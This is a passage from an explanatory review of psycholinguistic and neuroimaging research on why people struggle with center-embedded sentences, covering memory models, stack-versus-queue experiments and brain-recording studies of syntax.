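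Warren and Gibson asked 40 people to rate doubly nested sentences from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). People found the sentences easier when the innermost subject was "I" or "you" than when it was a name, a description such as "the scientist", or a "they" that referred to nobody mentioned. In a second experiment, with 60 people, difficulty ratings rose gradually as the innermost subject changed from "you" through "he" and names to "the reporter" and "a reporter". Versions of the same sentences without nesting showed no such trend.

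All of those nested sentences had the same depth, so the number of levels cannot be the whole explanation. Grodner and Gibson's second experiment compared sentences of different depths. "The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised scolded the medic" has depth 2. Without "who was", it has depth 1. Readers answered 75.5% of questions correctly for the deeper sentences and 76.7% for the shallower ones, a difference that was not reliable. The extra clause adds little difficulty, presumably because its verb comes immediately and the reader can complete the clause at once.

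Gibson still relies on distance as an explanation. Gibson (2025) argues that it accounts for many effects in both behavior and brain activity.

### Similar nouns in memory

In "the cat the dog the rat bit chased ran", the three subjects are also hard to tell apart, since each is a single animal that could plausibly bite, chase or run. Lewis and Vasishth (2005) built a computer model of reading in which this similarity is a main source of difficulty. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) describes how the model works. It stores pieces of the sentence as separate items, with no explicit record of word order, and retrieves them by their features. Each item has an activation level, which falls over time and rises whenever the model retrieves the item.

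In a simplified version of the model, "bit" triggers a search for a singular noun that can serve as a subject. "Cat", "dog" and "rat" all qualify, but "rat" is the most recent and therefore the most active, so the search probably succeeds. At "chased", the correct subject is "dog", but "rat" is still more recent, and the search at "bit" has just strengthened it. The model will therefore take longer to find "dog", or will retrieve "rat" by mistake. Psychologists call this retrieval interference. The full model searches by richer features, but it has the same problem whenever several items fit. A stack would not have this problem, because it returns items by position, however similar they are.

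Interference also explains why some doubly nested sentences are easy. In "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign", "I" cannot be the subject of "trusts", so the verb has one fewer candidate subject. In Lewis and Vasishth's simulations, doubly nested sentences ranged from relatively easy to extremely difficult.

Similarity alone does not explain the difficulty, though. The psycholinguist Thomas Bever proposed in 1970 that nested sentences are hard because their subjects are alike. To test this, Warren and Gibson moved the word "everyone" among the three subject positions. People found "The journalist who the photographer who everyone met liked was at the party" easier than a version that began with "Everyone" and had the photographer innermost. Both versions contain the same three subjects, so they should be equally hard if only similarity mattered. Dependency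 locality predicts the difference, because more connections cross the innermost subject than any other. The result counts against Bever's proposal more than against Lewis and Vasishth's, in which the time since a noun occurred also matters.

### Predicting from an imperfect memory

Distance and interference both affect how well readers recover earlier words. Another explanation is that a word is hard when the reader did not expect it. This alone cannot explain the trouble with nesting. After "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient", a reader who remembers every word knows that another verb must come, so "was surprising" should be easy, but readers slow down at such points. Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) propose in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* that readers predict the next word from a memory that is missing some of the earlier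 ones.

In their model, each of the last 20 words has a certain chance of surviving in memory, which depends on the word and on how many others have followed it. The model then works out what the missing words could have been, using its knowledge of English, and averages the predictions that follow from each possibility:

difficulty of w = −log Σ_c P(w | c) P(c | c′)

Here w is the next word, c′ is the incomplete memory and c is a possible version of the full text. The knowledge of English comes from GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI.

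Hahn and colleagues limited the average number of words the model retained, then used a training procedure to find the survival chances that made ordinary Wikipedia text most predictable within that limit. They call the model "resource-rational" because it makes the best use of a limited memory. The best policy was to keep recent words and rare words. A common word such as "that" is easily lost because it is usually easy to guess from the rest.

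Readers of nested sentences can guess wrongly about a word they have forgotten. Suppose a reader forgets the word "that" in "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient". The original could have been "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already complete. With invented numbers, let the "by" version have a probability of 0.7 and a 0.05 chance of being followed by another verb, and let the "that" version have a probability of 0.3 and a 0.8 chance. The overall chance of another verb is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275. If "fact" replaces "report", the "that" version might have a probability of 0.95, because "the fact by the doctor" is an unlikely phrase. The chance of another verb rises to about 0.76, so the same verb at the same depth should be easier to read after "fact".

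The prediction can be tested because nouns differ widely in how often "that" follows them. In English text, it follows "the fact" about 70% of the time and "the report" about 0.7% of the time. Hahn and colleagues had 100 English speakers read sentences in a "maze" task, choosing at each step between the correct next word and an unsuitable one. The sentences had depth 0 ("The report was surprising"), 1 or 2. Readers took 217 milliseconds longer at the final verb at depth 2 than at depth 1. In nested sentences, they were 166 milliseconds faster at that verb when the noun was "fact" than when it was "report". In sentences without nesting, they were 297 milliseconds slower with "fact", because they had reason to expect "that" instead of a verb.

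A second experiment with 200 people replicated these findings. It also found that readers were 96 milliseconds slower at the final verb when either noun could be the subject of the earlier verb. A report can annoy a patient but cannot cure one, so readers should be less likely to settle on the wrong reconstruction of "The report that the doctor cured the patient" than of the version with "annoyed".

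Dependency locality predicts the effect of depth but not the effect of "fact". Prediction from a perfect memory gives the right result only for sentences without nesting. A version of the model that forgets all words at the same rate fails to predict the effect of depth, and a version that remembers only the last few words fails to predict the advantage of "fact" in nested sentences. The experiments did not test interference between similar nouns, so that remains a possible explanation too. The model also treats memory as a list of words, but a reader may forget the wording of a clause and still remember what it meant.

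### The missing verb

Taking "sent" out of the sentence about the nanny leaves "The nanny who the agency which the neighbors recommended was adored". This is ungrammatical because "the agency" now has no verb, but many readers don't notice. Gibson and Thomas (1999) found that English speakers judged such sentences about as acceptable as complete ones. They attributed the illusion to memory overload, in which the reader has to keep track of three upcoming verbs and forgets one. This explanation fits the fact that people overlook the absence of the middle verb, which is the hardest to process according to dependency locality.

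The missing-verb illusion varies between languages, which a fixed limit on memory would not explain. Vasishth and colleagues (2010) found that English speakers read complete sentences more slowly than ones missing a verb, while German speakers reading German slowed down when the verb was missing. Dutch speakers reading Dutch do not show the illusion either.

The likely reason is word order. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so their speakers often have to wait for a verb and often meet several in a row. English speakers have much less practice at this. Better memory for sentences probably doesn't explain the difference, because German and Dutch speakers who notice a missing verb in their own language overlook it when they read English. Reading a second language may use up some memory, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a limit set only by the reader's memory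 capacity no longer looks plausible.

German speakers have a limit too. Hahn and colleagues asked people to complete openings such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat", which need three verbs. English speakers often supplied too few, and did so more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". To make the task about as hard in German, the researchers put the whole structure inside another clause, beginning "Klaus said that". German speakers then showed the same difference between nouns, as did Spanish speakers in a third version. Experience with a language seems to change how much nesting people can handle, but not to remove the limit. The imperfect-memory model allows for this because its reconstructions depend on what is common in the language.

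### Does failure point to a recursive grammar?

Trouble with nested sentences is not necessarily evidence against recursion. If the way people process sentences explains why they fail, the grammar itself needs no limit on depth. Trotzke, Bader and Frazier, in *Third Factors and the Performance Interface in Language Design*, even use the limits on complex center-embedding to support current views of universal grammar, the innate basis of language in Chomsky's theory.

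This argument is stronger if the same failure appears in tasks without any grammar. In *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, Larkin and Burns (1977) read lists aloud and asked people to pair the first item with the last, the second with the next to last, and so on, as a nested sentence requires. Different groups heard digits, letters followed by digits, or nouns followed by verbs. Another group heard real nested sentences and restated them as simple ones. The score is twice the number of correct pairs divided by the number of items recalled, so a perfect score is 1.

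| Material | 2 pairs (depth 1) | 3 pairs (depth 2) | 4 pairs (depth 3) | 5 pairs (depth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Letters and digits | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Nouns and verbs | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nested sentences | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

People find nested order hard even with digits, and they did about as well with sentences as with bare nouns and verbs. Larkin and Burns concluded that an overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain the difficulty, and that the difficulty grows smoothly with depth. The digit results support smooth growth more clearly than the sentence results do, as Larkin and Burns acknowledge. Accuracy on sentences fell mostly between depth 1 and depth 2. From depth 2 on, people got little more than one pair right per sentence, about what random pairing would produce.

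The usage-based account that Christiansen and Chater defend also predicts that people get steadily worse with depth, because the deeper the nesting, the less practice they have had. Even a perfectly smooth decline would therefore not favor a recursive grammar. The effect of noun type has a similar explanation. Warren and Gibson note that speakers don't usually introduce new people or things as the subject of a relative clause, so readers have seen far more clauses like "that I met" than clauses like "that a reporter met". Practice would also explain the German and Dutch results.

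Practice alone does not explain why readers slow down at verbs they have every reason to expect. To explain this, Hahn and colleagues needed both knowledge of what is common and a memory that loses words. Their model's knowledge of English comes entirely from a network trained on text, with no explicit recursive rule, so human failures can arise without such a rule. They are also possible in a reader who has one. Lakretz and colleagues describe a grammar in which each rule has a probability and the rule for center-embedding has a probability of 0.1, so using it twice multiplies the probability of the sentence by 0.01. This grammar is fully recursive but makes deep nesting rare and unexpected, and a reader who had it could also forget words.

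Giving people extra memory should in principle show whether they have a recursive rule, because only a truly recursive mechanism would then handle deeper nesting "without additional instruction", as Miller and Chomsky put it. They said that people are known to improve in this way with memory aids, but cited no experiment on sentences in that passage.

The experiments that followed do not settle the question. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD*, asked readers who did what to whom in complex nested sentences, after giving some of them written aids. Many readers with the aids got perfect scores, while those without them scored close to the minimum. However, the aids were themselves nested sentences, constructed to help readers discover the structure of the harder ones. They therefore taught readers as well as aiding their memory,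 and the usage-based account also predicts that teaching will help.

Larkin and Burns summarize other results from the same period, which are mixed. Stolz (1967) found that teaching people the structure did not radically improve comprehension. Blaubergs and Braine (1974) also taught the structure, and their participants then did worse on nested sentences than on unnested ones only when there were three or more clauses. Results from Freedle and Craun (1970) suggested that extra time and written aids help somewhat.

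A fair test would leave the sentence in view, allow unlimited time and give no examples or explanation. Warren and Gibson came close with questionnaires that had the sentences printed on the page, but they told people to go by their first impression and not to read anything twice. Success in a fair test would be more telling than the comparison with arithmetic suggests, because people learn long multiplication on paper, while hardly anyone has practiced untangling nested clauses that way.

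## Do people use a stack to keep track of nesting?

Miller and Chomsky proposed a memory limit that psychologists and linguists often describe as a stack overflowing. But a stack is only one kind of memory, and the hypothesis that people use one leads to specific predictions about which sentences are hard and how quickly people can find each stored item.

### What a parser has to store

A stack does not by itself explain why center-embedding is harder than other nesting, because the memory load also depends on when the parser builds each phrase. *Memory Requirements and Local Ambiguities of Parsing Strategies* (Abney and Johnson, 1991) compares three methods. A top-down parser builds a phrase before any of its parts, a bottom-up parser builds it after all of them, and a left-corner parser builds it as soon as the first part is complete. For each method, the paper counts the words and phrases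 that still lack a connection, which the parser has to keep in memory. The table below gives the largest counts, where n is the number of words.

| Parser | Left-branching | Right-branching | Center-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | n | 2 | about n/2 |
| Bottom-up | 3 | n + 1 | about n/2 |
| Left-corner | 2 | 3 | about n/2 |

Left-branching sentences nest phrases at the left edge, as in "Clara's neighbor's brother's dog ran", and right-branching ones nest them at the right edge. People understand both easily, and only the left-corner parser handles both with a small, fixed memory.

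We can check this by following a left-corner parser word by word. The version below starts with one item in its stack, the expectation of a sentence. After each word, it applies the rules of the grammar and keeps in the stack only what is still missing from the sentence. The numbers show how many items are in the stack after each word, assuming the parser always picks the right rule. They are lower than some of Abney and Johnson's figures because we count expectations instead of unconnected words and phrases.

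```
Left-branching:
Clara's   neighbor's   brother's   dog   ran
   2          2            2        1     0

Right-branching:
Clara   said   that   Anna   thought   that   Ben   left
  1      1      1      1        1       1      1     0
```

After "Clara's", the stack holds an unfinished sentence and a missing noun. "Neighbor's" supplies the noun but is itself a possessive that needs one, so the stack still holds two items. In the right-branching sentence, "Clara" replaces the expected sentence with an expected verb phrase, "said" replaces the verb phrase with an expected "that" clause, and "that" replaces the clause with an expected sentence again.

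In a center-embedded sentence, the parser cannot drop the outer clause, because part of it comes after the inner one.

| Word | Items in the stack, top item last | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the | rest of main sentence; noun | 2 |
| cat | rest of main sentence; clause about the cat | 2 |
| the | rest of main sentence; rest of cat clause; noun | 3 |
| dog | rest of main sentence; rest of cat clause; clause about the dog | 3 |
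| the | rest of main sentence; rest of cat clause; rest of dog clause; noun | 4 |
| rat | rest of main sentence; rest of cat clause; verb for "rat" | 3 |
| bit | rest of main sentence; verb for "dog" | 2 |
| chased | verb for "cat" | 1 |
| ran | nothing | 0 |

After "rat", the stack holds one item for each missing verb. The most it holds at any point in the sentence is 4 items, compared with 3 for "the cat the dog chased ran" and 2 for "the cat ran". Each further level of nesting would add one.

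*Left-Corner Parsing and Psychological Plausibility* (Resnik, 1992) showed that a left-corner parser needs little memory for right-branching sentences only if it uses an operation called composition. When the parser reads "said", it immediately treats the verb phrase starting there as the one it expected, so it has to store only the fact that it still needs a "that" clause. If it waited until the verb phrase was complete, it would store another item for every new clause, and right-branching sentences would strain memory as much as center-embedded ones.

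The exact slot counts depend on details of the parser. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (Noji, 2016) compares the version above, which it traces to Resnik, with one that starts from an empty stack. In the second version, the stack also grows only with center-embedding, but "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president" has one level of center-embedding, where psycholinguists count two. The prediction that the stack grows with center-embedding is therefore firmer than any prediction about the number of slots.

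Left-corner parsing correctly predicts which kind of nesting is hard, but any memory that holds several unfinished clauses would fill up in the same way. To find out whether people use a stack, researchers need cases where the order of retrieval matters.

### Crossed and nested verbs

A device that uses a stack should handle nested dependencies more easily than crossed ones. In a crossed pattern, the first item it needs is at the bottom of the stack, so it has to move everything above that item somewhere else, such as to a second stack.

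Dutch and German allow a direct comparison of nested and crossed dependencies. To say "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim", both languages put the nouns in the order Hans, Peter, children. German then orders the verbs "swim help seen", so the last noun goes with the first verb and the dependencies are nested. Dutch orders them "seen help swim", so the first noun goes with the first verb and the dependencies cross.

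Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986), in *Crossed and Nested Dependencies in German and Dutch*, played recordings of such sentences to native speakers, who rated the difficulty of each on a nine-point scale and answered questions about some of them. To allow for other differences between the languages, the researchers compared every sentence with a right-branching paraphrase. Relative to their paraphrases, the Dutch sentences were easier than the German ones and led to more correct answers, and the advantage grew with the number of verbs. There were two German groups, which heard different forms of the final verb, and one of them did as well as the Dutch listeners on sentences with only two verbs.

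*Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Yadav, Frank and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with written sentences and analyzed only those with the verb form each German reader preferred. Participants read at their own pace in one experiment and saw the words one at a time at a fixed pace in another. They rated difficulty on a 100-point scale. Again relative to paraphrases, the German disadvantage was about 12 points with two verbs and 4 with three in the self-paced experiment, and about 3 and 8 in the fixed-pace one. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the languages. The ratings therefore favored Dutch again, but only modestly, and the evidence that this advantage grows with depth is mixed.

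Practice does not easily explain this. Yadav and colleagues searched web text for the verb pairs in their sentences and found about 78 per million sentences in German and 52 in Dutch, so German readers had probably seen more of them. Sequences of three verbs were too rare to compare, with three examples in Dutch and none in German. De Vries and colleagues (2012), in *Processing multiple non-adjacent dependencies*, also found a disadvantage for nesting in artificial sequences. With three nested pairs, people had trouble with the middle one, but not when the pairs crossed. Whether they were native speakers of German or Dutch made little difference.

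These results count against a plain stack, which should make nesting the easier pattern, but they don't rule out every kind of stack. Yadav and colleagues note that the results fit a "suitably structured stack" if difficulty depends on how long an item stays in it. The results also fit dependency locality, because the longest link in the three-verb pattern spans six words in German and four in Dutch. Difficulty ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

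### Retrieval by content

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly people retrieve an earlier word. Lewis and Vasishth describe McElree, Foraker and Dyer (2003) as one of the few attempts to determine how retrieval works in sentence comprehension. In this method, people must respond at different times after a critical word. How quickly their accuracy rises shows the speed of retrieval, and its final level shows how often retrieval succeeds.

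McElree and colleagues placed zero, one or two clauses between a verb and its subject or object. Extra clauses lowered accuracy but did not slow retrieval. Searching through a list should take longer when there are more items to pass, so people seem to go straight to the word they need. Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006) estimate that each retrieval takes about 80 to 90 milliseconds. They describe it as comparing the features required by the verb with everything in memory at once.

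Constant retrieval speed alone does not rule out a stack, because the top item takes the same time to reach however long ago it was added. Interference between similar nouns is stronger evidence against a stack.

Retrieval by content is not enough for nested sentences either, because several nouns may fit the same verb. The dissertation *The structure of memory meets memory for structure in linguistic cognition* points out that such retrieval is poorly suited to restricting a search to the phrases that the grammar allows. People must therefore keep some record of order or of the relations between phrases. Lewis and colleagues report that people retrieve information about order slowly, one item at a time. Readers could find a word by its content but still search step by step when a task depends on order.

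### A direct test with shapes

Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, tested which kind of memory people use to keep track of order. They recruited 100 adults online and showed them blue and red shapes scattered across a screen. Each blue shape had a red counterpart, and participants had to work out by trial and error the order in which to click all the shapes. Half learned a nested order, such as blue moon, blue crown, red crown, red moon. The other half learned a crossed order, such as blue moon, blue crown, red moon, red crown.

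Training began with two lists of four shapes, and both groups learned them equally quickly. The first test mixed shapes from the two lists. The nested group got 77% of sequences completely right and the crossed group 91%, while someone who had learned only to click blue before red would get 50%. The researchers then introduced new shapes in sets of four, six and eight. Each set began with five trials without corrections, which gave these results:

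| Shapes | Nested group correct | Crossed group correct | Expected from "blue before red" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 86% | 50% |
| 6 | 44% | 76% | 17% |
| 8 | 55% | 72% | 4% |

The nested group's fall from 79% to 44% suggests that many of its members had learned a pattern for exactly four shapes. Anyone who knew to click the red shapes in the reverse order of the blue ones should have had little trouble with six, because three blue shapes are easy to remember. Participants then practiced with six shapes and received corrections. When eight shapes appeared, accuracy did not fall again, so by then at least some people had a rule that covered a depth they had never practiced. The nested group produced a fully crossed order in 16% of trials with six shapes and 12% with eight, while the crossed group almost never produced a nested one.

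*Discovery of a Recursive Principle* (Cho, Szkudlarek and Tabor, 2016) reports similarly gradual learning with a variant of aⁿbⁿ, which people can master by counting. Training on two levels helped people reach the third more than training on one level and an unrelated sequence did, but they did not succeed immediately. People can evidently learn a general rule, though they may first need practice at more than one depth.

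To find out whether people used a stack or a queue, Ferrigno and colleagues timed the clicks on the red shapes. Suppose a participant has clicked four blue shapes, A, B, C and D. In the nested order, the participant then clicks the red partners of D, C, B and A. A stack has D on top, followed by C, B and A, so each click should take about the same time. A queue can only be searched from the front, so the participant has to go through A, B and C to reach D, then start again to find C. The four searches take 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps, so each click should be faster than the one before. For n pairs the total is n(n + 1)/2 steps, compared with n for the crossed order, where a queue already has the items in the right sequence.

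The click times matched what a queue would predict. From one red click to the next, the nested group sped up by about 137 milliseconds with six shapes and 186 with eight. The crossed group sped up much less, by about 36 milliseconds with six shapes and 82 with eight. This analysis covered only fully correct sequences and left out the pause before the first red click, when participants might have been doing something else, such as looking over the red shapes. The pattern also held among participants who were right more than 80% of the time, so it was not due only to people who had failed to learn the rule.

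The researchers also built two computer models, one with a stack and one with a queue, and fitted them to the training trials, including those with errors. In both models, each memory operation took time and could go wrong. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit. The queue model's score was 2,250 points better in the nested condition, but the stack model's was 791 points better in the crossed condition.

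That second result is odd, because no theory holds that people use stacks for crossed sequences but not for nested ones. Ferrigno and colleagues trace it to the pause before the first red click, which grew with the number of shapes. The stack model predicts this growth in the crossed condition, because more items have to move to a second stack. But the pause also grew in the nested condition, and so did the pause before the first blue click, where the stack model predicts no growth. The researchers suggest that people were scanning the display, which takes longer with more shapes. This is plausible, but neither model included scanning, so comparing the models gives weaker evidence for a queue than the falling click times do.

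They then used the queue model to estimate why people made mistakes. Errors from not knowing the rule were about twice as common in the nested condition (12% against 6%). Memory errors differed clearly only with eight shapes (12% against 8%). Nested orders were therefore harder to learn as well as to produce. One possible reason is that people using a queue can easily notice when an order repeats, but have to search to notice when it is reversed.

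Ferrigno and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to language. Their participants arranged shapes, probably by following a deliberate rule such as "reds in reverse". In a sentence, an embedded clause describes the noun it follows, but the paired shapes shared only their form. The task tested whether people got the order right, but not what hierarchical structure, if any, they assigned to it. Ferrigno and colleagues also cite McElree's finding that retrieval speed is constant as a reason to doubt that people search a queue when they understand sentences.

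The kind of memory people use may also depend on the task. In earlier experiments that Ferrigno and colleagues review, participants saw whole strings of letters at once and judged whether they followed a rule. The participants relied on visible symmetry in the nested strings, and could no longer reject incorrect strings when the experimenters removed that cue. This suggests that they had viewed each string as a whole, without using a stack or a queue.

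### A recursive rule without a stack

Evidence for a queue is not evidence against recursion. The nested order follows the recursive rule X → aXb, and a person can carry it out with a queue as follows:

1. Store the blue shapes in the order of the clicks.
2. Search from the front for the last blue shape whose red partner is still unclicked.
3. Click that partner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pair is complete.

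None of these steps depends on the number of pairs. The procedure treats every level alike, so it is recursive even though it runs as a loop. A stack would produce the same sequences with less searching, so the click times are evidence about how people store the shapes. Success with eight shapes before any practice at that length is much stronger evidence of a general rule than success with four, which monkeys can also achieve.

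Sentence parsing does not require a literal stack either. *Left‐Corner Parsing With Distributed Associative Memory Produces Surprisal and Locality Effects* describes a left-corner parser that uses an associative memory, which retrieves one item when given another linked to it. The parser's accuracy declines smoothly as center-embeddings get longer. People could therefore parse sentences in the same order as a left-corner parser, and have trouble with center-embedded ones, without storing unfinished clauses in a stack.

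## What do brain recordings show about how nested structure is built?

Reading times and click times are indirect evidence about memory, because they measure only what people do with the items they have stored. Brain recordings can measure activity partway through a sentence, when the reader must be keeping track of unfinished phrases. But few researchers have recorded brain activity while people read sentences with more than one level of center-embedding, so most of the evidence is about how the brain combines words into phrases of any kind.

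### The language network and how to record it

Research on syntax in the brain has concentrated on two areas of the left hemisphere. Broca's area lies low in the frontal lobe, in a fold called the inferior frontal gyrus. Anatomists divide it into Brodmann area 44 at the back and area 45 in front, which differ in how their cells form layers. The posterior temporal cortex lies above and behind the ear, mainly along a groove called the superior temporal sulcus.

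A bundle of nerve fibers, the superior longitudinal fasciculus, joins the two areas. Friederici, Bahlmann and colleagues traced it in four people with a scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibers (*The brain differentiates human and non-human grammars*). They also traced a separate bundle from the frontal operculum, which is next to Broca's area but deeper in the brain, to the front of the temporal lobe.

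Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity. It can locate activity to within a few millimeters, but the blood response peaks about six seconds after the neural activity. These experiments typically present one word every 600 milliseconds, so about ten words go by in that time. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. Its timing is precise to the millisecond, but researchers must estimate where in the brain the fields come from.

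Electrodes inside the skull record brain activity with precise timing and location. Only patients have them, usually people with epilepsy whose doctors are planning surgery, and the doctors choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need. Researchers often analyze the "high-gamma" part of the signal, meaning fluctuations faster than about 60 per second, because it reflects the average firing of neurons near the electrode, though it does not distinguish individual neurons.

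### Nested strings and nested clauses

In 2006, Friederici and colleagues used fMRI to test whether Broca's area responds specifically to nesting. Thirty-six people each learned one of two artificial grammars by trial and error. Syllables with "e" or "i" belonged to class A, and syllables with "o" or "u" to class B. One grammar alternated the classes, as in ABAB, while the other put all the A's before an equal number of B's, as in AABB. Two days later, in the scanner, participants judged whether new strings followed the grammar they had learned. Incorrect strings produced more activity than correct ones in the frontal operculum in both groups, but in Broca's area only in the group that had learned the AABB grammar.

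The AABB grammar was also harder. In the scanner, people misjudged 15.5% of its strings, compared with 6.5% of the alternating ones. Friederici and colleagues argued that difficulty did not explain the result, because Broca's area responded to errors in much the same way in the nine best learners of the AABB grammar as in the eight weakest. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

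Counting is a bigger problem, because people can recognize AABB strings just by counting the As and Bs. In *The Neural Basis of Recursion and Complex Syntactic Hierarchy*, Friederici, Bahlmann and colleagues (2011) accept that the 2006 data do not show whether people counted or built a nested structure. They describe a 2008 follow-up in which each A syllable had to match a particular type of B syllable, with the pairs in nested order. The same people also learned a grammar in which A and B syllables alternated. Area 44 was more active for nested strings than for alternating ones, even when the researchers compared only correct strings. This answers the objection about counting and the worry that Broca's area had merely reacted to errors. Memory could still explain the difference, because matching syllables were next to each other in the alternating strings and often far apart in the nested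 ones.

Makuuchi, Bahlmann and colleagues (2009), in *Segregating the core computational faculty of human language from working memory*, tried to separate the effects of embedding and distance. Eighteen German speakers read sentences that began "Peter wusste, dass" (Peter knew that), followed by a clause of ten words. In German word order, a clause with two levels of embedding looks roughly like this: "Maria, who Hans, who good looked, loved, Johann kissed had". The researchers varied the number of relative clauses and the distance between the main subject and its verb, which are "Maria" and "had" in this example.

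| Type of clause | Levels of embedding | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded, long | 2 | 8 |
| Embedded, short | 1 | 4 |
| Simple, long | 0 | 8 |
| Simple, short | 0 | 4 |

Embedded clauses produced more activity than simple ones in area 44, and longer distances produced more activity just above it, in the inferior frontal sulcus. The two areas also became more strongly coupled during embedded clauses. Makuuchi and colleagues concluded that area 44 handles syntax, while the sulcus supplies memory. They cite a study of patients with degenerative brain disease in which those with less gray matter in the sulcus understood center-embedded sentences less well. This finding fits the idea that memory limits nesting, but a bounded mechanism would need memory too.

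The simple clauses had one subject and one verb each. The embedded clauses had two or three of each, so readers also had to understand more events and avoid confusing similar nouns. Any of these differences could have raised activity in area 44. A better control would contain the same number of clauses, placed one after another instead of embedded.

The design also allows a test of whether activity in area 44 increases with depth. Among the embedded clauses, the long ones had two levels and the short ones had one. If each level added activity, the difference between long and short clauses should have been larger for embedded clauses than for simple ones. Makuuchi and colleagues did not detect this interaction, though with 18 participants they may have missed a small effect. The result shows that area 44 responds to the presence of relative clauses, but it does not show that the response depends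 on their depth.

Comparing nested with crossed order avoids the problem of extra nouns and verbs, because both orders involve several noun-verb pairs. *Differential networks for processing structural dependencies in human language* reports an fMRI experiment that made this comparison. Nested sentences produced more activity than crossed ones in the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and also in premotor, temporal and parietal areas. The extra activity was therefore not confined to Broca's area.

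### Activity that grows with the size of a phrase

*Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences* (Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene, 2011) tested the effect of phrase size on brain activity without using center-embedding. The researchers reasoned that if the brain stores a phrase by adding something for each word, larger phrases should produce more activity. Twenty French speakers read 12-word sequences in the scanner. The words formed phrases of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 words, ranging from unrelated words to a full sentence such as "I believe that you should accept the proposal of your new associate". Another 20 people read versions in which nonsense words replaced the content words, so the sentence began "I tosieve that you should begept".

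With real words, activity grew with phrase size in six areas along the superior temporal sulcus and in the inferior frontal gyrus. With nonsense words, it grew only in the posterior temporal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, and the effect was statistically weaker. Growth was mostly logarithmic, so going from 6 words to 12 added about as much activity as going from 1 to 2. Several areas also responded later to larger phrases.

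The nonsense words are a good control for familiarity, since nobody has seen these sequences before. Familiar word sequences might otherwise explain the result without any phrases, because words within a phrase predict each other better than words across a phrase boundary. Pallier and colleagues also showed people fragments that occur in real sentences but cross a phrase boundary, such as "new car are very". These produced less activity than complete phrases of the same length.

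All the phrases in this experiment were right-branching. A left-corner parser needs no more memory at the end of a right-branching sentence than near its beginning, so the growing activity probably does not reflect a stack of unfinished clauses. The activity could instead reflect the structure already built, or the meaning readers attach to it.

Ohta, Fukui and Sakai (2013), in *Syntactic Computation in the Human Brain*, came closer to measuring depth. They proposed that a key factor in left inferior frontal gyrus activity is the "degree of merger", the number of times merging has been repeated within a structure, and tested this with several types of nonsense-word sentences. But this measure counts every phrase inside another phrase, whatever their types, so a high degree does not require self-embedding.

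### Is there a region for syntax?

*Evolution of the neural language network* (Friederici, 2016) argues that a small circuit builds syntactic structure and may be fundamental to the human capacity for syntax. The circuit consists of area 44 and the fiber bundle that connects it to the temporal cortex. *Merge in the Human Brain* (Zaccarella and Friederici, 2015) supports this account by comparing phrases with lists of words, a simpler test than one using embedded clauses. Phrases produced more activity than lists in one part of area 44, while the frontal operculum responded equally to both.

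Other studies point to different places. In the experiment by Pallier and colleagues, one peak in the frontal lobe had an 80% chance of lying in area 45 and a 20% chance of lying in area 44, and another was farther forward. A dedicated region should presumably appear in the same place each time.

Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues questioned whether any brain region is selective for syntax. In *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network* (2020), they repeated several types of experiment that earlier researchers had used as evidence for such a region. They located the language areas in each participant separately, because the positions of these areas vary between people and averaging across a group can blur them. Both syntax and word meaning activated the whole network, and no area responded more strongly to syntax. Shain and colleagues (2024) used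 the same approach in *Distributed sensitivity to syntax and semantics throughout the language network* and also found that areas throughout the network responded to both.

This is strong evidence that no brain region processes syntax independently of word meaning. It also casts doubt on Pallier and colleagues' division between areas that need real words and areas that do not, which relied on comparing two groups of people. But each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of a huge number of neurons. Neurons specialized for syntax could lie among neurons specialized for meaning, and the scanner would register a mixture.

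*Grammatical analysis as a distributed neurobiological function* describes the left frontal and temporal areas as critical for complex grammar, but argues that a system spanning both hemispheres also contributes.

If area 44 builds hierarchies in general, it might do so outside language too. Nakai and Okanoya (2018), in *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, showed 20 Japanese students a sentence followed by a sum, or the reverse, with either matching or different structures. For example, "3 × 4 + 8" groups its first two numbers, just as "the strong bear sleeps" groups its adjective and noun. Neurons often respond less to something repeated, and the inferior frontal gyrus was less active when the structures matched. The effect appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, and people did not respond faster to matching pairs. Nakai and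 Okanoya also mention patients with severe grammatical impairments who kept various numerical abilities, so arithmetic cannot depend entirely on the same circuit as grammar.

Friederici and colleagues acknowledge in their 2011 review that area 44 also takes part in tasks outside language, including one with nested sequences of shapes. They suggest that it becomes specific to language through the network it works with, which for sentences includes the posterior temporal cortex. This brings their account closer to the distributed one. The two accounts still differ on whether area 44 makes a special contribution to that network or does the same work as the other areas to a different degree.

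Finding where the brain builds nested structure would not settle whether it is recursive, because a network spread over both hemispheres could run a recursive procedure and a single small region could run a bounded one.

### Rhythms that follow phrases

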